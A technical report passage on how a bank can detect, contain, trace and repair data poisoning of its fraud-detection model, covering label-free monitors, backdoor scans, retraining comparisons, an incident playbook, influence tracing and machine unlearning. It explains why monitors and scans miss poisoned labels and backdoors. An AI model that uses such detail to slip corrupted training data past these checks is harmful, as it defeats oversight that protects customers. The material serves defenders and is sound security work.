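Most monitoring software compares recent data with data from an earlier period. *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) distinguishes feature drift, a change in the payments themselves, from concept drift, a change in which payments turn out to be fraud. Tests on the payment fields can detect feature drift, but detecting concept drift requires labels, because prediction errors can't be measured without them.

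*Evidence Sufficiency* used 590,540 online payments to test three monitors that need no labels, which tracked the model's scores, the payment fields and the model's uncertainty. When the researcher added noise to three fields, the monitors detected it in every period. He then left the fields alone and relabelled frauds as genuine, until the recorded fraud rate in the last of five periods was 0.2% instead of 3.4%. The relabelling did not change the monitors' readings.

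This result follows from the design, since the monitors never read the labels and the model was not retrained on the false ones. It shows that such monitors can't detect false labels, but it doesn't test whether they would detect a model that had learned from them. Solozobov, who wrote both papers, got the same zero response on 1.37 million loans.

Monitoring scores might miss corruption even in a retrained model, as the example bank shows. A common measure, the population stability index (PSI), adds up (p − q) × ln(p/q) over bands of scores, where p and q are the shares of payments in each band before and after. Solozobov describes a PSI above 0.2 as the usual threshold for raising an alarm. With two bands, flagged and accepted, the bad update changes the flagged share from 0.560% to 0.546%, which gives a PSI of about 0.000004. Even within the damaged segment, where the flagged share falls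 from 12.3% to 6.1%, the PSI is only about 0.05. Counting the segment's flags would work much better, because the count over two days falls from about 40 to 20, a drop of more than three standard deviations.

With a million payments in each period, statistical tests are too sensitive. In the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, a gap of about 0.2 percentage points is enough to be significant. Customers' habits shift by more than that for many reasons. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models in which every such test was highly significant but none of the results mattered in operation. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a literature review, also warns that shifts in the data may not affect a model's performance.

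Estimates of missed fraud based on the model's own scores could be misleading. If the scores are accurate probabilities, adding them up over the accepted payments gives the expected number of missed frauds. But a poisoned model has learned to give the attacker's payments low scores, so the estimate may stay flat or fall while the real number rises. *Evidence Sufficiency* notes that such methods usually overestimate performance when the relation between payments and fraud changes.

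Comparison with a reference model avoids this problem and looks like the most useful signal for detecting poisoning. Neither of Solozobov's studies tested it, because public datasets do not include several deployed models, so it has less evidence from direct tests than the other signals.

### Scanning the model for backdoors

A backdoor scan examines the trained model itself. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026) summarises a multi-year programme on such scans run by IARPA, the US intelligence research agency. One method, weight analysis, looks for statistical anomalies in the model's parameters. It is fast and works best on small models when the examiner has a set of reference models. Another, trigger inversion, works backwards from the model to find a pattern that would activate the backdoor. It takes much more computing but was arguably the more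 successful approach in the programme's competitions.

Reese and colleagues also report that a technique effective on one kind of AI often failed on another, so good results on images are weak evidence that it will work on payments. Scans can also find "natural" trojans, which are shortcuts that a model learned without any attack, such as associating cows with grass. A fraud model might learn that payments to a tax office are always genuine. A thief could perhaps exploit that shortcut, but finding it wouldn't show that anyone had planted it.

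Tajalli and colleagues tested two backdoor scans on neural networks trained on tabular data, including card payments. Neural Cleanse looks for the smallest change to a record that makes the model predict each class, and raises an alarm if one class needs an unusually small change. Beatrix looks for unusual correlations inside the network. Both missed every backdoor. On the card data, Neural Cleanse gave the backdoored models scores of 0.66 to 0.67 and the clean ones 0.67 to 0.69, all far below the alarm threshold of 2.

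These results are less informative than they look. Neural Cleanse measures how far a class lies from the median of all classes, in units of the typical distance. With only two classes, both lie equally far from the median, so the score is about 0.67 whatever the model has learned, and a model with the classes "fraud" and "genuine" could never reach the threshold. Beatrix seems to have the same problem, since its most common result, −0.39, is the natural logarithm of that score. Only the forest-cover dataset, with seven classes, could properly test Neural Cleanse, and there the highest score, 1.91, belonged to a clean model.

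A bank that wants to use trigger inversion should therefore ignore the standard score and compare the size of the change with the size needed for its own earlier models. This idea still needs testing. The two scans also depend on the internal workings of neural networks, and Tajalli and colleagues report no results from them for XGBoost, so a bank that uses boosted trees has even less evidence to guide it.

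Searching the training records for the trigger did little better in the same study. Spectral Signatures failed in more than 75% of cases, although it was given the share of data that was poisoned. Isolation Forest, a common outlier detector, flagged 520 records in a dataset with 520 poisoned ones, but all the flagged records were clean. A scan that finds nothing is therefore no reason to clear a suspicious model.

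### Ruling out the simpler causes

The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025) lists model drift, evasion and data poisoning as separate types of incident. They can look identical in the first days because each makes the model miss more fraud. The bank can start protecting customers before it knows the cause, as the next section explains. To find the cause, it should start with the quickest checks.

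1. **Late labels.** The bank counts frauds by the date of payment and compares periods at the same age. If staff have just cleared a backlog of old complaints, recall appears to fall when counted by the date of the report, but not when counted by the date of payment.
2. **A software fault.** The bank sends the trusted set through the live system, including the code that computes the features. If the scores differ from those recorded when it approved the model, something other than retraining has changed. *From Tea Leaves to System Maps* (2025), a survey of monitoring, separates natural drift from "unnatural" drift caused by mismatched data formats and pipeline errors. Checks on fixed relations between fields, for example that an account number determines the country, can find faults in incoming payments that the trusted set wouldn't reveal.
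3. **The timing.** The bank runs the previous model on the same recent payments. If that model catches the missing frauds, the update probably caused the loss. If it misses them too, the cause may be drift or evasion, or corruption that began earlier. The date on which losses began is a weaker clue. With an update every 14 days, an unrelated change has about a one in five chance of starting within a day of one.

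### Retraining and comparing

In the core test, the bank trains three new models with the same code and settings but different data, to find which data produce the fault. The first uses the original training set. The second uses the same payments with reconciled labels, which add complaints that arrived after the freeze and correct any verdict that contradicts its case file. The third uses only data from before the suspected corruption. All three then score the same payments from the weeks since the update, which none of them has trained on, and the bank sets each model's threshold so that all three flag the same number of payments.

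The test payments need the best labels available, so analysts should first review the disagreements in the damaged segment. The bank should repeat the first run several times, changing only the random seed, to learn how much the results vary by chance.

The table shows how many of the segment's 100 frauds each model might catch. The live model catches 40.

| Original data | Reconciled labels | Older data | Most likely cause |
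|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 80 | 80 | A faulty or altered model file, or a software fault |
| 40 | 80 | 80 | Wrong labels in the recent data |
| 40 | 80 | 40 | A new kind of fraud, with labels that arrived too late |
| 40 | 40 | 40 | Drift or plain evasion |
| 40 | 40 | 80 | Undecided |

This table is based on reasoning about how models learn, so before relying on the procedure, a bank should test it on a model that the bank itself has poisoned. Real results will also be less clear-cut. If correcting the labels raises the count from 40 to 60, for example, bad labels explain only part of the loss.

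When all three models fail, the missed frauds help to separate evasion from drift. If they involve only a few recipients or devices, and the payments all just escape the model's rules, this suggests that someone has studied the model. Losses spread over many unrelated accounts fit drift better. However, all three models would also fail if corruption began before the older data was collected, or if someone had altered the customer histories that the models share. The bank can test for altered histories by recomputing the features without the payments that customers later disputed. If the live model then catches the frauds without retraining, the histories were at fault.

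In the undecided case, something in the recent data harms the model and correcting the known labels doesn't help. The data may contain unreported frauds, or correctly labelled practice payments between a gang's own accounts. Customers may also have changed their habits, which would justify a more lenient model. The older model's false alarms help to distinguish corruption from drift. If it catches the 80 frauds and flags about the usual 200 genuine payments, the live model's leniency wasn't justified, and corruption becomes more likely. If it flags 1,000 genuine payments, drift is the better explanation, unless most of them come from a few linked accounts.

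Wrong labels don't prove intent. If the model recovered after the bank reversed verdicts that someone had changed without explanation, the bank has strong evidence of tampering. If it recovered after the bank added customer complaints that had arrived late, the wrong labels could have come from ordinary thieves who never thought about retraining or from a gang that was relying on it. Larger thefts after each update, sent to the same recipients, would point to a gang, but successful thieves often raise their amounts anyway.

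An attacker can make the diagnosis harder by injecting poisoned records during genuine drift, a possibility described in *Adversarial Concept Drift Detection under Poisoning Attacks for Robust Data Stream Mining* (2020). If the example bank had just launched a new type of transfer, it would expect unusual payments and more disagreement with its reference models. Models trained on older data would have no examples of the new transfers, so only the reconciled labels and analysts' reviews would still be informative.

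## Writing the playbook for the first hours and days

A playbook is a written procedure for one kind of incident. It states what starts the response, who may decide what, and in which order people act, so that nobody has to work this out while customers are losing money. A playbook for a poisoned fraud model has to work before anyone knows the cause, because the tests that separate poisoning from drift take time. Brennen (2026) of In-Q-Tel, an investment firm that serves the US intelligence agencies, warns in *AI Incident Response Guidebook* that it can take weeks to understand why an AI system went wrong. Brennen recommends that every AI system have a short-term containment plan before it goes into use.

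### Templates a bank can start from

NIST's general guidance on computer-security incidents is Special Publication 800-61. Its third revision, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management* (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025), replaced a 2012 edition. It no longer gives detailed instructions for handling an incident, because the details change too often and vary too much between organisations. Instead, it groups its recommendations under six functions, three for preparation (govern, identify, protect) and three for the incident itself (detect, respond, recover). A bank can use the recommendations as a list of what to settle in advance, such as which roles may shut systems down, but it has to write the steps itself.

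The guidance defines an incident as something that endangers information or a system "without lawful authority", or that breaks security rules. Falsifying labels clearly meets this definition when an analyst does it. If a gang sends money between its own accounts to teach the model that a pattern is harmless, that may not qualify, because the gang has not broken into any system. A security team that applies the definition strictly could decline the case. The bank's playbook should therefore call for a response when the model makes errors, without waiting for proof of an intrusion.

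NIST may soon issue separate guidance on attacks against AI, including data poisoning, and on misuse and malfunction, according to plans set out in *AI Incident Management* (Raunak and Cihon, 2026). In the first days a bank can't tell which kind of incident it is dealing with, so it needs one procedure that covers both. Most alarms will probably turn out not to be attacks. Brennen reports that 95% of 169 publicly reported AI incidents between 1988 and 2021 involved no attacker, although successful poisoning would rarely reach the press.

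The Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, gets closer to a usable procedure in its AI Incident Response Framework. The title page is dated 27 October 2025, and OASIS Open's *Coalition for Secure AI Releases Two Actionable Frameworks for AI Model* (2025) announced the release on 18 November 2025. CoSAI recommends that each playbook describe the type of incident, explain how to detect it, judge its severity, contain it, remove the cause and recover, and set out what to tell people inside and outside the organisation.

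Its sample playbook for poisoned training data covers only detection. Software scans the training set for shifts in the data and odd labels, and the procedure ends after a person reviews the anomaly scores and confirms how likely poisoning is. It has no steps for containment or recovery if the reviewer finds poisoning. The file also sets an anomaly threshold of 0.85, but neither step refers to it, and the number means little without a specified way to calculate the scores. If the scores were percentile ranks, 150,000 of the example bank's payments would exceed the threshold at every update.

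CoSAI's sample playbook for data poisoning has no containment steps or recovery procedures, although its file lists finance as one of the two industries it is meant for. CoSAI's *Defending AI Systems* (2025), a post promoting the framework, claims that every playbook in the collection includes both. The neighbouring samples for attacks on language models include steps to isolate the affected session and alert security staff. CoSAI classifies the poisoning sample as a detection playbook, and its format allows one playbook to start another, so a bank could attach a second one for containment.

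The framework's response plan covers only language models and systems built on them. Much of the monitoring data it calls for, such as prompts and retrieved documents, doesn't exist for a model that scores payments. Other items, including the model version and measures of drift, still apply.

CoSAI's example responsibility matrix has four roles: an incident commander, an AI engineer, legal and compliance staff, and communications staff. The engineer takes a model offline, but the commander answers for that decision after consulting legal staff. The engineer both carries out the technical investigation and answers for it. CoSAI tells organisations to adapt the matrix, and a bank would have to add fraud operations, the department that works through the alerts, and model risk, the team that checks models independently of the people who build them. In a poisoning case, the engineer may be a suspect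 or may have approved the corrupted data, so someone else should answer for the investigation.

A fraud team therefore has to add triggers based on missed fraud, a way to freeze retraining, containment measures that work on payments, and named people with authority to use them.

### What financial bodies have published

Financial authorities published a lot about AI in 2026, but mostly controls and principles. In February the US Treasury released an AI risk management framework for the financial sector. It has 230 control objectives and more than 400 pages of examples of evidence for auditors, according to Mondaq's *Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework* (2026). The framework recommends AI-specific incident response procedures and a central record of AI incidents, according to *US Treasury publishes AI risk Guidebook for financial institutions* (2026). A related paper on AI-enhanced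 fraud, listed by Grant Thornton, includes advice on incident response, but fraud committed with AI is a different problem from a corrupted fraud model.

In November the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued an AI framework for its examiners. National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework* (2026) mentions procedures to suspend AI systems and reverse harmful actions, but the framework is about generative AI and autonomous agents, so a conventional fraud model would fall outside it. The Financial Stability Board's October report, which PYMNTS's *FSB Says Banks Need to Have Company-Wide AI Regulation* (2026) summarises, is broader and covers matters such as the duty of a firm's board to oversee AI. *Preparing the Enterprise for AI-Enabled Vulnerability Discovery*, from the industry's information-sharing body FS-ISAC, addresses AI that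 finds software flaws.

Under draft guidance in a UK consultation on cyber resilience, firms should be able to rebuild critical systems without relying on backups that an attacker may have compromised, according to The Paypers' *FCA, BoE, and PRA issue cyber resilience guidance* (2026). An old fraud model is this kind of backup, since it may be corrupted too.

A bank that wants a step-by-step procedure for responding to a poisoned fraud model will probably have to write its own. Other banks may have written one and kept it private, because publishing it would show attackers what the bank monitors.

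### Triggers and severity

Most of the triggers come from the bank's data checks and monitoring. The example bank could respond to a recall alarm in any segment, a group of unexplained label mismatches, or a training snapshot that fails its hash check. Warnings can also come from outside, such as from a supplier that has found tampering in its list of fraudulent accounts. Nelson and colleagues recommend giving third parties a way to report such problems.

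A weak trigger should start only a response that causes little disruption. The recall alarms on 100 segments would go off by chance six to seven times a year. The example bank can tolerate that many short halts in retraining, but not that many rollbacks. It could halt retraining after any one trigger and declare an incident only when a second, independent sign supports the first. OWASP (2025), a software-security foundation, also separates the factors to consider before declaring an incident from the incident's severity.

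To set priorities, Nelson and colleagues suggest looking at how critical the system is, how far the incident affects its function and data, who the attacker might be, and how easily the organisation can recover. Money alone would be a poor guide. The 40 extra frauds in the damaged segment cost €20,000 every two weeks, against normal fraud losses of €200,000. But if an employee changed the labels, she could do it again, possibly in a more expensive segment. The example bank could use these levels:

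| Level | What the bank knows | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Low | One trigger, no confirmed extra losses | Halt retraining, copy the evidence, investigate |
| Medium | More fraud getting through in one segment, cause unknown | Also choose a containment measure the same day |
| High | Signs of unauthorised changes, or losses in several segments | Also bring in senior management and review everyone's write access |

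### Halting retraining

Halting retraining comes first because another update could make the damage harder to undo. If the next update is two days away and the false labels are still in the data, the bank will train a second corrupted model. At least one more update would take place during an investigation lasting several weeks.

A halt also causes little disruption and is easy to reverse, and customers don't notice it. The bank can therefore let any duty manager order a halt without proof, and require two people to lift it.

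The halt has to cover model launches as well as the training job, because a newly trained model may already be waiting to go live. If the bank uses a pretrained model that works from labelled example rows, staff must stop refreshing those rows. If it trains a model jointly with other banks, it should stop exchanging updates. The bank should also suspend automatic deletion of old models and logs. Analysts can continue to record verdicts in the append-only ledger.

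Halting retraining doesn't protect customers, because the live model still misses the extra frauds and each accepted fraud still alters a customer's history. If the real cause is drift, the halt also delays the retraining that would fix it. The bank should review the halt after a fixed time, such as three working days.

### Copying the evidence before changing the model

CoSAI recommends making forensic copies, including copies of the model's parameters, before containment. For a fraud model, this matters because the diagnosis depends on repeating the original training run and scoring the same payments again. A hasty rollback could overwrite the files this requires. The example bank should copy:

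- the live model, its threshold and the rules that turn its score into a decision
- the training snapshot with its signed hash, the training code, the settings and the random seed
- the complete label history, the database audit logs and the login records
- the features and scores of recent payments, as the live system computed them

Responders could easily overlook the features. These change with every payment, so the bank may be unable to reconstruct the exact inputs the model received a week ago.

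Someone from security should make the copies and store them where neither analysts nor data engineers can alter them, since the culprit could be in either group. Formal chain-of-custody records show who handled each piece of evidence and when. Nelson and colleagues accept that not every incident requires them, and tell organisations to consider whether prosecution is possible. In the first hours a bank can't rule out a dishonest employee, so it should keep these records from the start.

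The delay costs the example bank little. A loss of €20,000 over two weeks is about €60 an hour, so three hours of copying costs about €180. If the whole model had failed and recall had dropped to 50%, the same three hours would cost about €2,700. The bank can also start holding payments in the damaged segment during the copying, because holding payments doesn't change the model file or the training data.

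If an intruder may still have access, security staff might want to watch him for a while before locking him out. Nelson and colleagues warn that such a delay can be dangerous, and advise consulting the legal department before observing an attacker in an isolated system. While retraining is halted, any labels the intruder changes can't reach a new model, but he could still steal data or move on to other systems.

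### Choosing a containment measure

Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026) reports that US regulators have asked banks how they would shut down autonomous AI systems. A bank that shuts down a corrupted fraud model needs something to use instead, because accepting every payment would cost far more than keeping the model.

Suppose that the newest model the bank is sure of is several months old. In the damaged segment, this model catches 80 frauds where the live one catches 40. Everywhere else it is out of date and misses 100 more frauds than the live model. Total recall would be 75%, five points below normal. The 100 frauds cost €50,000 every two weeks, so rolling back the whole bank pays only if

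40 × L > €50,000, which means L > €1,250,

where L is the average loss from one of the extra frauds in the damaged segment. At the usual €500, rollback saves €20,000 and costs €50,000.

L may not stay at €500, because a thief whose payments succeed is likely to try larger ones. In one case in the Milan simulations, thieves who got past an undefended model increased their takings by an average of 83% a week. If L grew at that rate, it would pass €1,250 about halfway through the second week. Other thieves might also find the gap. Even if L stayed at €500, rollback would save more than it cost once it stopped more than 100 frauds in the segment. The bank should therefore repeat the calculation every day.

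The table compares the options over two weeks, assuming a loss of €500 per fraud, five minutes to review each payment, and analysts who recognise every fraud they review.

| Measure | Frauds missed, whole bank | Loss | Genuine payments stopped or held in the segment | Extra analyst hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the live model | 440 | €220,000 | 100 | 0 |
| Roll back everywhere | 500 | €250,000 | 200 | 12 |
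| Use the older model in the segment only | 400 | €200,000 | 200 | 12 |
| Hold and review every payment in the segment | 380 | €190,000 | 2,180 | 178 |
| Block the segment | 380 | €190,000 | 2,180 | 0 |

Using the older model only in the damaged segment looks best. If the bank already runs that model for reference, it has the scores and needs only a rule to apply them to the segment. The bank should build and test this rule before an incident, since few people will want to change the payment system for the first time during one. The measure also depends on the older model being clean and on knowing the segment's boundaries. It would not stop a backdoor whose trigger also works in other segments.

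Manual review is practical only when the group of payments is small. The live model accepts 2,140 payments in the segment, and reviewing them would occupy slightly more than two full-time analysts. But in the first hours the bank may know only that the losses lie somewhere in a broader payment type, with 20,000 payments every two weeks. Reviewing all of those would take 1,667 hours, or about 21 full-time analysts, compared with about six for the bank's normal 5,600 alerts at the same pace. This would prevent €20,000 of extra losses, or €12 for each hour of an analyst's time, which is probably less than that hour costs the bank.

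Blocking the segment takes no analyst time but turns away 2,180 genuine payments. According to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026), a law firm's account of the UK consultation, containment can itself cause harm and can take an important service outside its impact tolerance, the most disruption the firm has said it can accept. The article discusses cutting off access for computer accounts, but blocking payments could have the same effect.

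Each measure should also have an end date. Nelson and colleagues distinguish between emergency workarounds that last hours, temporary ones that last up to two weeks, and permanent solutions. The example bank might hold payments in the segment for a day while it copies the evidence, then use the older model there for up to two weeks.

### Who decides

Departments can reasonably disagree about containment. At the example bank, fraud operations, which deals with the victims, wants to block the segment today. The data scientists suspect drift and point out that a full rollback would let more fraud through. Security wants the labelling system left untouched until it knows who has been using it. The model risk team objects that nobody has tested the older model on current payments. Legal staff want written reasons before the bank turns away thousands of honest customers or accuses an employee,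 and are also watching the reporting deadlines.

The bank can settle some of these disputes by running the older model on last week's payments and showing the model risk team the results the same day. But no test can settle how many genuine payments the bank should stop to prevent one fraud. One person has to decide that, and it should be the executive responsible for both fraud losses and service to customers, because the data scientists would be judging their own model and the security team is responsible for neither.

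Nelson and colleagues suggest an incident lead for each incident, and note that senior leaders may keep the authority over high-impact actions such as shutting down critical services. The example bank could divide the decisions like this:

| Decision | Who decides | Limit or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Halt retraining | Any duty manager | Review after three working days |
| Copy evidence and restrict access | Head of security | Inform human resources if an employee is involved |
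| Hold payments in one segment | Duty manager in fraud operations | 24 hours |
| Use an older model, in a segment or everywhere | Executive for fraud losses and customer service | Two weeks |
| Resume retraining | The same executive | Model risk must agree |

The model risk team can therefore prevent a return to normal but can't delay an emergency measure. The executive also needs a deputy. If neither answers within an hour, the incident lead could apply the older model to the damaged segment but not to the whole bank, since the smaller change takes little effort and is easy to reverse.

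Robert Saul of Amazon Web Services notes in NIST's *Speakers, Presenters, Panelists* (2026), the programme for a workshop on AI incidents, that the engineers and data scientists who know a model's history may never have taken part in an incident response. The playbook should list the names and telephone numbers of the people who can restore an older model, and they should have practised doing so at least once on a test system.

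The incident lead should also log each decision, noting what people knew at the time and what they were guessing. A&O Shearman warns that early accounts tend to become the settled record, and that UK supervisors examine whether senior managers took reasonable steps. If someone writes "poisoning" on the first morning, the word may still be in the file after tests point to drift.

### Standing down

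Because of the label delay, the example bank can't judge recall in the segment until at least ten days after containment. It could end the response once recall is back to normal for payments of the same age, the investigators have found the cause or recorded what they have ruled out, and every temporary measure has ended or has an owner and an end date. Nelson and colleagues recommend a report on the incident, the response and the lessons at this point, and CoSAI advises a review within one to two weeks.

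If the bank suspects an unused backdoor, even normal recall doesn't close the incident. It stays open until the bank has replaced the model with one it has good reason to trust.

If the cause turns out to be drift, the bank can lift the halt and retrain straight away. It should still keep the file, because one unexplained group of wrong labels may be an accident, but three in a year from the same analyst's cases would deserve another look.

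## Finding the corrupted records and restoring a clean model

If the evidence points to corrupted training data, the bank has to find out when the corruption began and which records it affected. The date determines which stored models are safe to use, and the list of records determines how the bank can repair the current model.

### Dating the corruption

The quickest way to find which update introduced the fault is to run every stored model on the same confirmed frauds. Suppose the fault in the example bank's damaged segment has gone unnoticed for three updates. The models from 70 and 56 days ago catch about 80 of the segment's 100 frauds, while those from 42, 28 and 14 days ago catch about 40. The fault therefore entered the model at the update 42 days ago.

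A bank that has kept only its training snapshots can rerun the old training jobs instead. With a year's 26 snapshots, it needs at most five runs if it starts in the middle and halves the range each time. This works only if the fault persisted once it appeared, and if the older models had learned to recognise this kind of fraud.

The first faulty model gives the latest date on which the corruption could have begun. In the leaf with 120 frauds, the decision did not change until the 21st false label. Someone may have falsified a few labels in earlier periods without visible effect, so the bank should also check the snapshots from before the first faulty model.

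The label history can narrow down when the corruption began to a single day. The example bank trains each model on one period's payments, so a fault that lasts for three updates must have a cause that keeps producing false labels. Suppose an intruder altered the labelling tool so that it stores "genuine" for certain alerts that analysts closed as fraud. The analysts' written notes reveal the false labels, and the earliest note that contradicts its label is 47 days old.

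To find out who altered the tool, the bank needs the access log from that day. It keeps access logs for 30 days, so it deleted this one 17 days ago, before it suspended log deletion at the start of the incident. The surviving logs show only honest analysts closing cases under their own names. The bank can still correct the labels from the notes, but it can't tell how the intruder got in or what else he changed.

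The retention period has to cover the time until the next update, the time until someone notices the fault, and the time until someone preserves the logs. Since chargebacks can arrive months after a payment, a year seems reasonable. Storing the snapshots is unlikely to be a problem. The Milan study had 174 candidate features. At eight bytes per feature, a million payments would take up about 1.4 gigabytes, and a year's snapshots about 36 gigabytes. If privacy rules require the bank to delete a customer's records sooner, it should log the deletion, because the snapshot's hash will no longer match.

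Many banks train on overlapping periods, so the same payment appears in several snapshots and they can compare its label from one to the next. A change from "genuine" to "fraud" usually means a late complaint. A change from "fraud" to "genuine" is more suspicious and should have a documented reason. Because of the overlap, a single batch of false labels can also do harm for months. Under the Milan weighting formula, a six-week-old record still counts for 79% of a new one.

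### Measuring the influence of each record

The bank can also start from one fraud that the model wrongly accepted and look for the training records responsible. *Finding Influential Training Samples for Gradient Boosted Decision Trees* (2018) defines the influence of a training record z on the prediction for a payment x as

I(z, x) = L(y, F(x)) − L(y, F₋z(x)),

where y is the payment's true label, F is the model, F₋z is the model retrained without z, and L is the loss, a measure of error. A positive value means that the record made the error larger.

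In the corrupted leaf, 99 records carry the label "fraud" and 101 carry the label "genuine", so the score is 0.495. Without one of the "genuine" records it would be 99/199, or 0.497. If the loss for a fraud is the negative logarithm of its score, the influence of that record is

−ln(99/200) + ln(99/199) = ln(200/199) ≈ 0.005.

All 101 records labelled "genuine" have the same influence, although 80 of those labels are correct and 21 are false. Influence shows which records support a wrong decision, but an analyst still has to find out which of those records have false labels.

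To compute influence exactly, the example bank would have to retrain its model a million times, which would take 19 years at ten minutes per run. Researchers have therefore developed approximations. *Adapting and Evaluating Influence-Estimation Methods for Gradient-Boosted Decision Trees* (2022) compared several on 22 datasets and four widely used programs for boosted trees. One called BoostIn performed at least as well as existing methods and ran about 10,000 times as fast.

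A bank can test such a ranking by deleting the top records and retraining. *TREX* (2020) did this for tree models, removing the most influential training records in steps of 10% and measuring how quickly performance on 50 test cases got worse. Its own method generally found the records whose removal did the most damage. This confirms that the ranking identifies records that matter to the model, but it doesn't test whether the method can find poisoned ones. Steps of 10% are also very coarse for a bank, because each would remove 100,000 payments.

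### Tracing groups of poisoned records

Poisoned records usually work as a group, and removing one may change almost nothing. Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022), in *Poison Forensics*, therefore searched for groups. Their method starts with one wrong decision, for example a fraud x that the model accepted as "genuine". It sorts the training records into two clusters according to how they affect the model's parameters, then estimates how the model would behave without each cluster. A cluster D₁ counts as innocent if

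ℓ(F(x), "genuine") ≥ ℓ(F⁻(x), "genuine"),

where F⁻ is the model without D₁ and ℓ is the loss measured against the attacker's label. In other words, removing the cluster has not made the model any less confident in the wrong answer. The method discards the innocent cluster, splits the remainder again, and continues until it can't discard any more.

In one experiment on images, the loss was 0.09 for the original model, 0.02 without an innocent cluster of records and 6.91 without a poisoned one. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, at least 98.4% of the records the method flagged were poisoned, and it found at least 96.8% of the poisoned records. Each search took between two minutes and three and a half hours. The test closest to payment data used 600,000 records about harmless and malicious software files, and took about an hour. A standard influence calculation for neural networks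 scored less than 69% on both measures for a small image dataset, and had not finished after 15 days on a large one.

Shan and colleagues also tried the method on 2,000 evasion attacks and 500 ordinary errors, and it never misidentified one as poisoning. A bank with a neural network could use it as another way to tell poisoning from evasion. But the backdoor tests on images used training data that was 10% poisoned, which would be 100,000 payments at the example bank. Fraud data is also extremely unbalanced, and *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning* (Jia, Fang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the method does less well on such data. An attacker might also craft a wrong decision that makes an innocent data supplier look responsible. Shan and colleagues want a person to confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

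The published method is designed for neural networks, but the condition applies to any model. A bank that uses boosted trees could group its records by analyst, supplier or day, then retrain the model with one group left out at a time. If removing one supplier's records makes the model catch the missed fraud again, the bank knows to look at those records first. Twenty groups would take 20 runs, or a little over three hours at ten minutes each. Removing an honest supplier's records might have the same effect if they include many correctly labelled genuine payments, so the bank would still have to check the labels.

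For models that several banks train together, Jia and colleagues trace the members' updates instead of their records. They give member i the score

sᵢ = −Σₜ αₜ ∇ℓ(x, "genuine"; wₜ) · gᵢ,ₜ.

Here wₜ is the shared model in round t, gᵢ,ₜ is member i's update and αₜ is the learning rate. The gradient ∇ℓ points in the direction that makes the model less likely to accept the fraud x, so the minus sign gives a high score to a member whose updates made acceptance more likely. An honest bank with many genuine payments may also score highly, so the method computes a second score on an unrelated input. The honest bank scores highly on that input too, while the attacker scores highly mainly on the fraud.

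In experiments with up to 100 members, a fifth of them malicious, this method classified 95% to 100% of the members correctly. The coordinator needed between 3 and 22 gigabytes of storage to save the updates during training. A consortium of banks may have only a dozen members, which would give the method far fewer scores to separate into groups.

### Choosing a repair

The bank has to close the attacker's route before it retrains. CoSAI lists replacing keys and access tokens alongside cleaning the data and retraining. If the example bank left the altered labelling tool in place, its training data would contain new false labels by the next update.

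| Repair | What the bank needs | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Retrain on the last clean snapshot | A snapshot from before the corruption | Misses newer kinds of fraud |
| Correct the false labels and retrain | A nearly complete list and the true labels | Overlooked records remain |
| Remove suspect records and retrain | A nearly complete list | Also loses examples of fraud |
| Machine unlearning | A neural network and a list of records | May leave the damage in place |

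Retraining on an old snapshot produces roughly the model that the bank had at that time. If the bank still has that model and trusts the saved file, it gains nothing by retraining on the snapshot alone. The snapshot is more useful as a base to which the bank can add recent payments that analysts have checked.

Correcting labels is better than removing records when the bank can establish the true labels. In the damaged leaf, correcting all 21 labels restores the score to 0.600. Removing those records raises it only to 99/179, or 0.553, because the model has 21 fewer frauds to learn from. Removal makes more sense when the payment itself is suspect, for example because it carries a backdoor trigger or came from a gang's practice account.

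Both repairs depend on finding nearly all the corrupted records. In *Corrective Machine Unlearning*, experimenters manipulated 1% of a training set, removed 80% of the manipulated records and retrained, but the remaining 20% still did harm. The danger is probably greatest with backdoors, because a few dozen poisoned rows can be enough to create one, and clean records don't contain the trigger, so training on them doesn't correct what the model learns from it. If the bank can't confidently identify the poisoned records, it should leave out everything from the compromised source until staff have checked it.

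### Machine unlearning

Machine unlearning edits a trained model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain records. Researchers developed it partly because privacy law can require a company to delete a person's data, and it could take much less computation than retraining a large network.

In *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024) tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier and a language model that judged film reviews. They gave each method the complete list of poisoned records and up to 10% of the computing used in the original training. None consistently matched retraining.

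In one test, 1,250 poisoned images out of 50,000 reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69.6%. Retraining without them gave 89.2%. The simplest unlearning method, which just continues training on the clean images, reached 86.7%, but three others left the model no more accurate than chance. More worryingly for a bank, the simplest method usually failed against targeted poisoning even when accuracy was close to that of a retrained model, so checking only overall accuracy would make the repair look successful. A standard privacy test for whether a model retains traces of a record also wrongly indicated that most of the methods had succeeded.

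Pawelczyk and colleagues offer two explanations, which they checked on simpler models. Removing poisoned records requires a larger change in the parameters than removing the same number of ordinary records. That change is also nearly perpendicular to the direction in which clean data moves the model, so further training on clean data does little to undo the damage.

Later work has not overturned this result. *MUBox* (2025) tested unlearning against label flipping and backdoors, again with a full list of the poisoned records, and found that success depended heavily on the type and settings of the attack. The January 2026 revision of Pawelczyk and colleagues' paper still concludes that these methods offer limited benefit over retraining. An attacker may even remove the speed advantage, since *Hard to Forget* (2021) describes poisoned records designed to slow unlearning.

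Unlearning may be more useful when the bank has found only some of the poisoned records. *Corrective Machine Unlearning* reports that Selective Synaptic Dampening removed a simple backdoor when given only 10% of the manipulated data. The method weakens the parameters that matter most to the known poisoned records, and the undiscovered records presumably rely on the same parameters. In *Potion*, Schoepf and Foster (2024) reduced the average loss of accuracy from 5.68% to 1.41%. Even the smaller loss could be expensive for a bank. If the example bank's accuracy fell by 1.41 percentage points, it would make about 14,100 more wrong decisions every two weeks, on top of the current 4,400.

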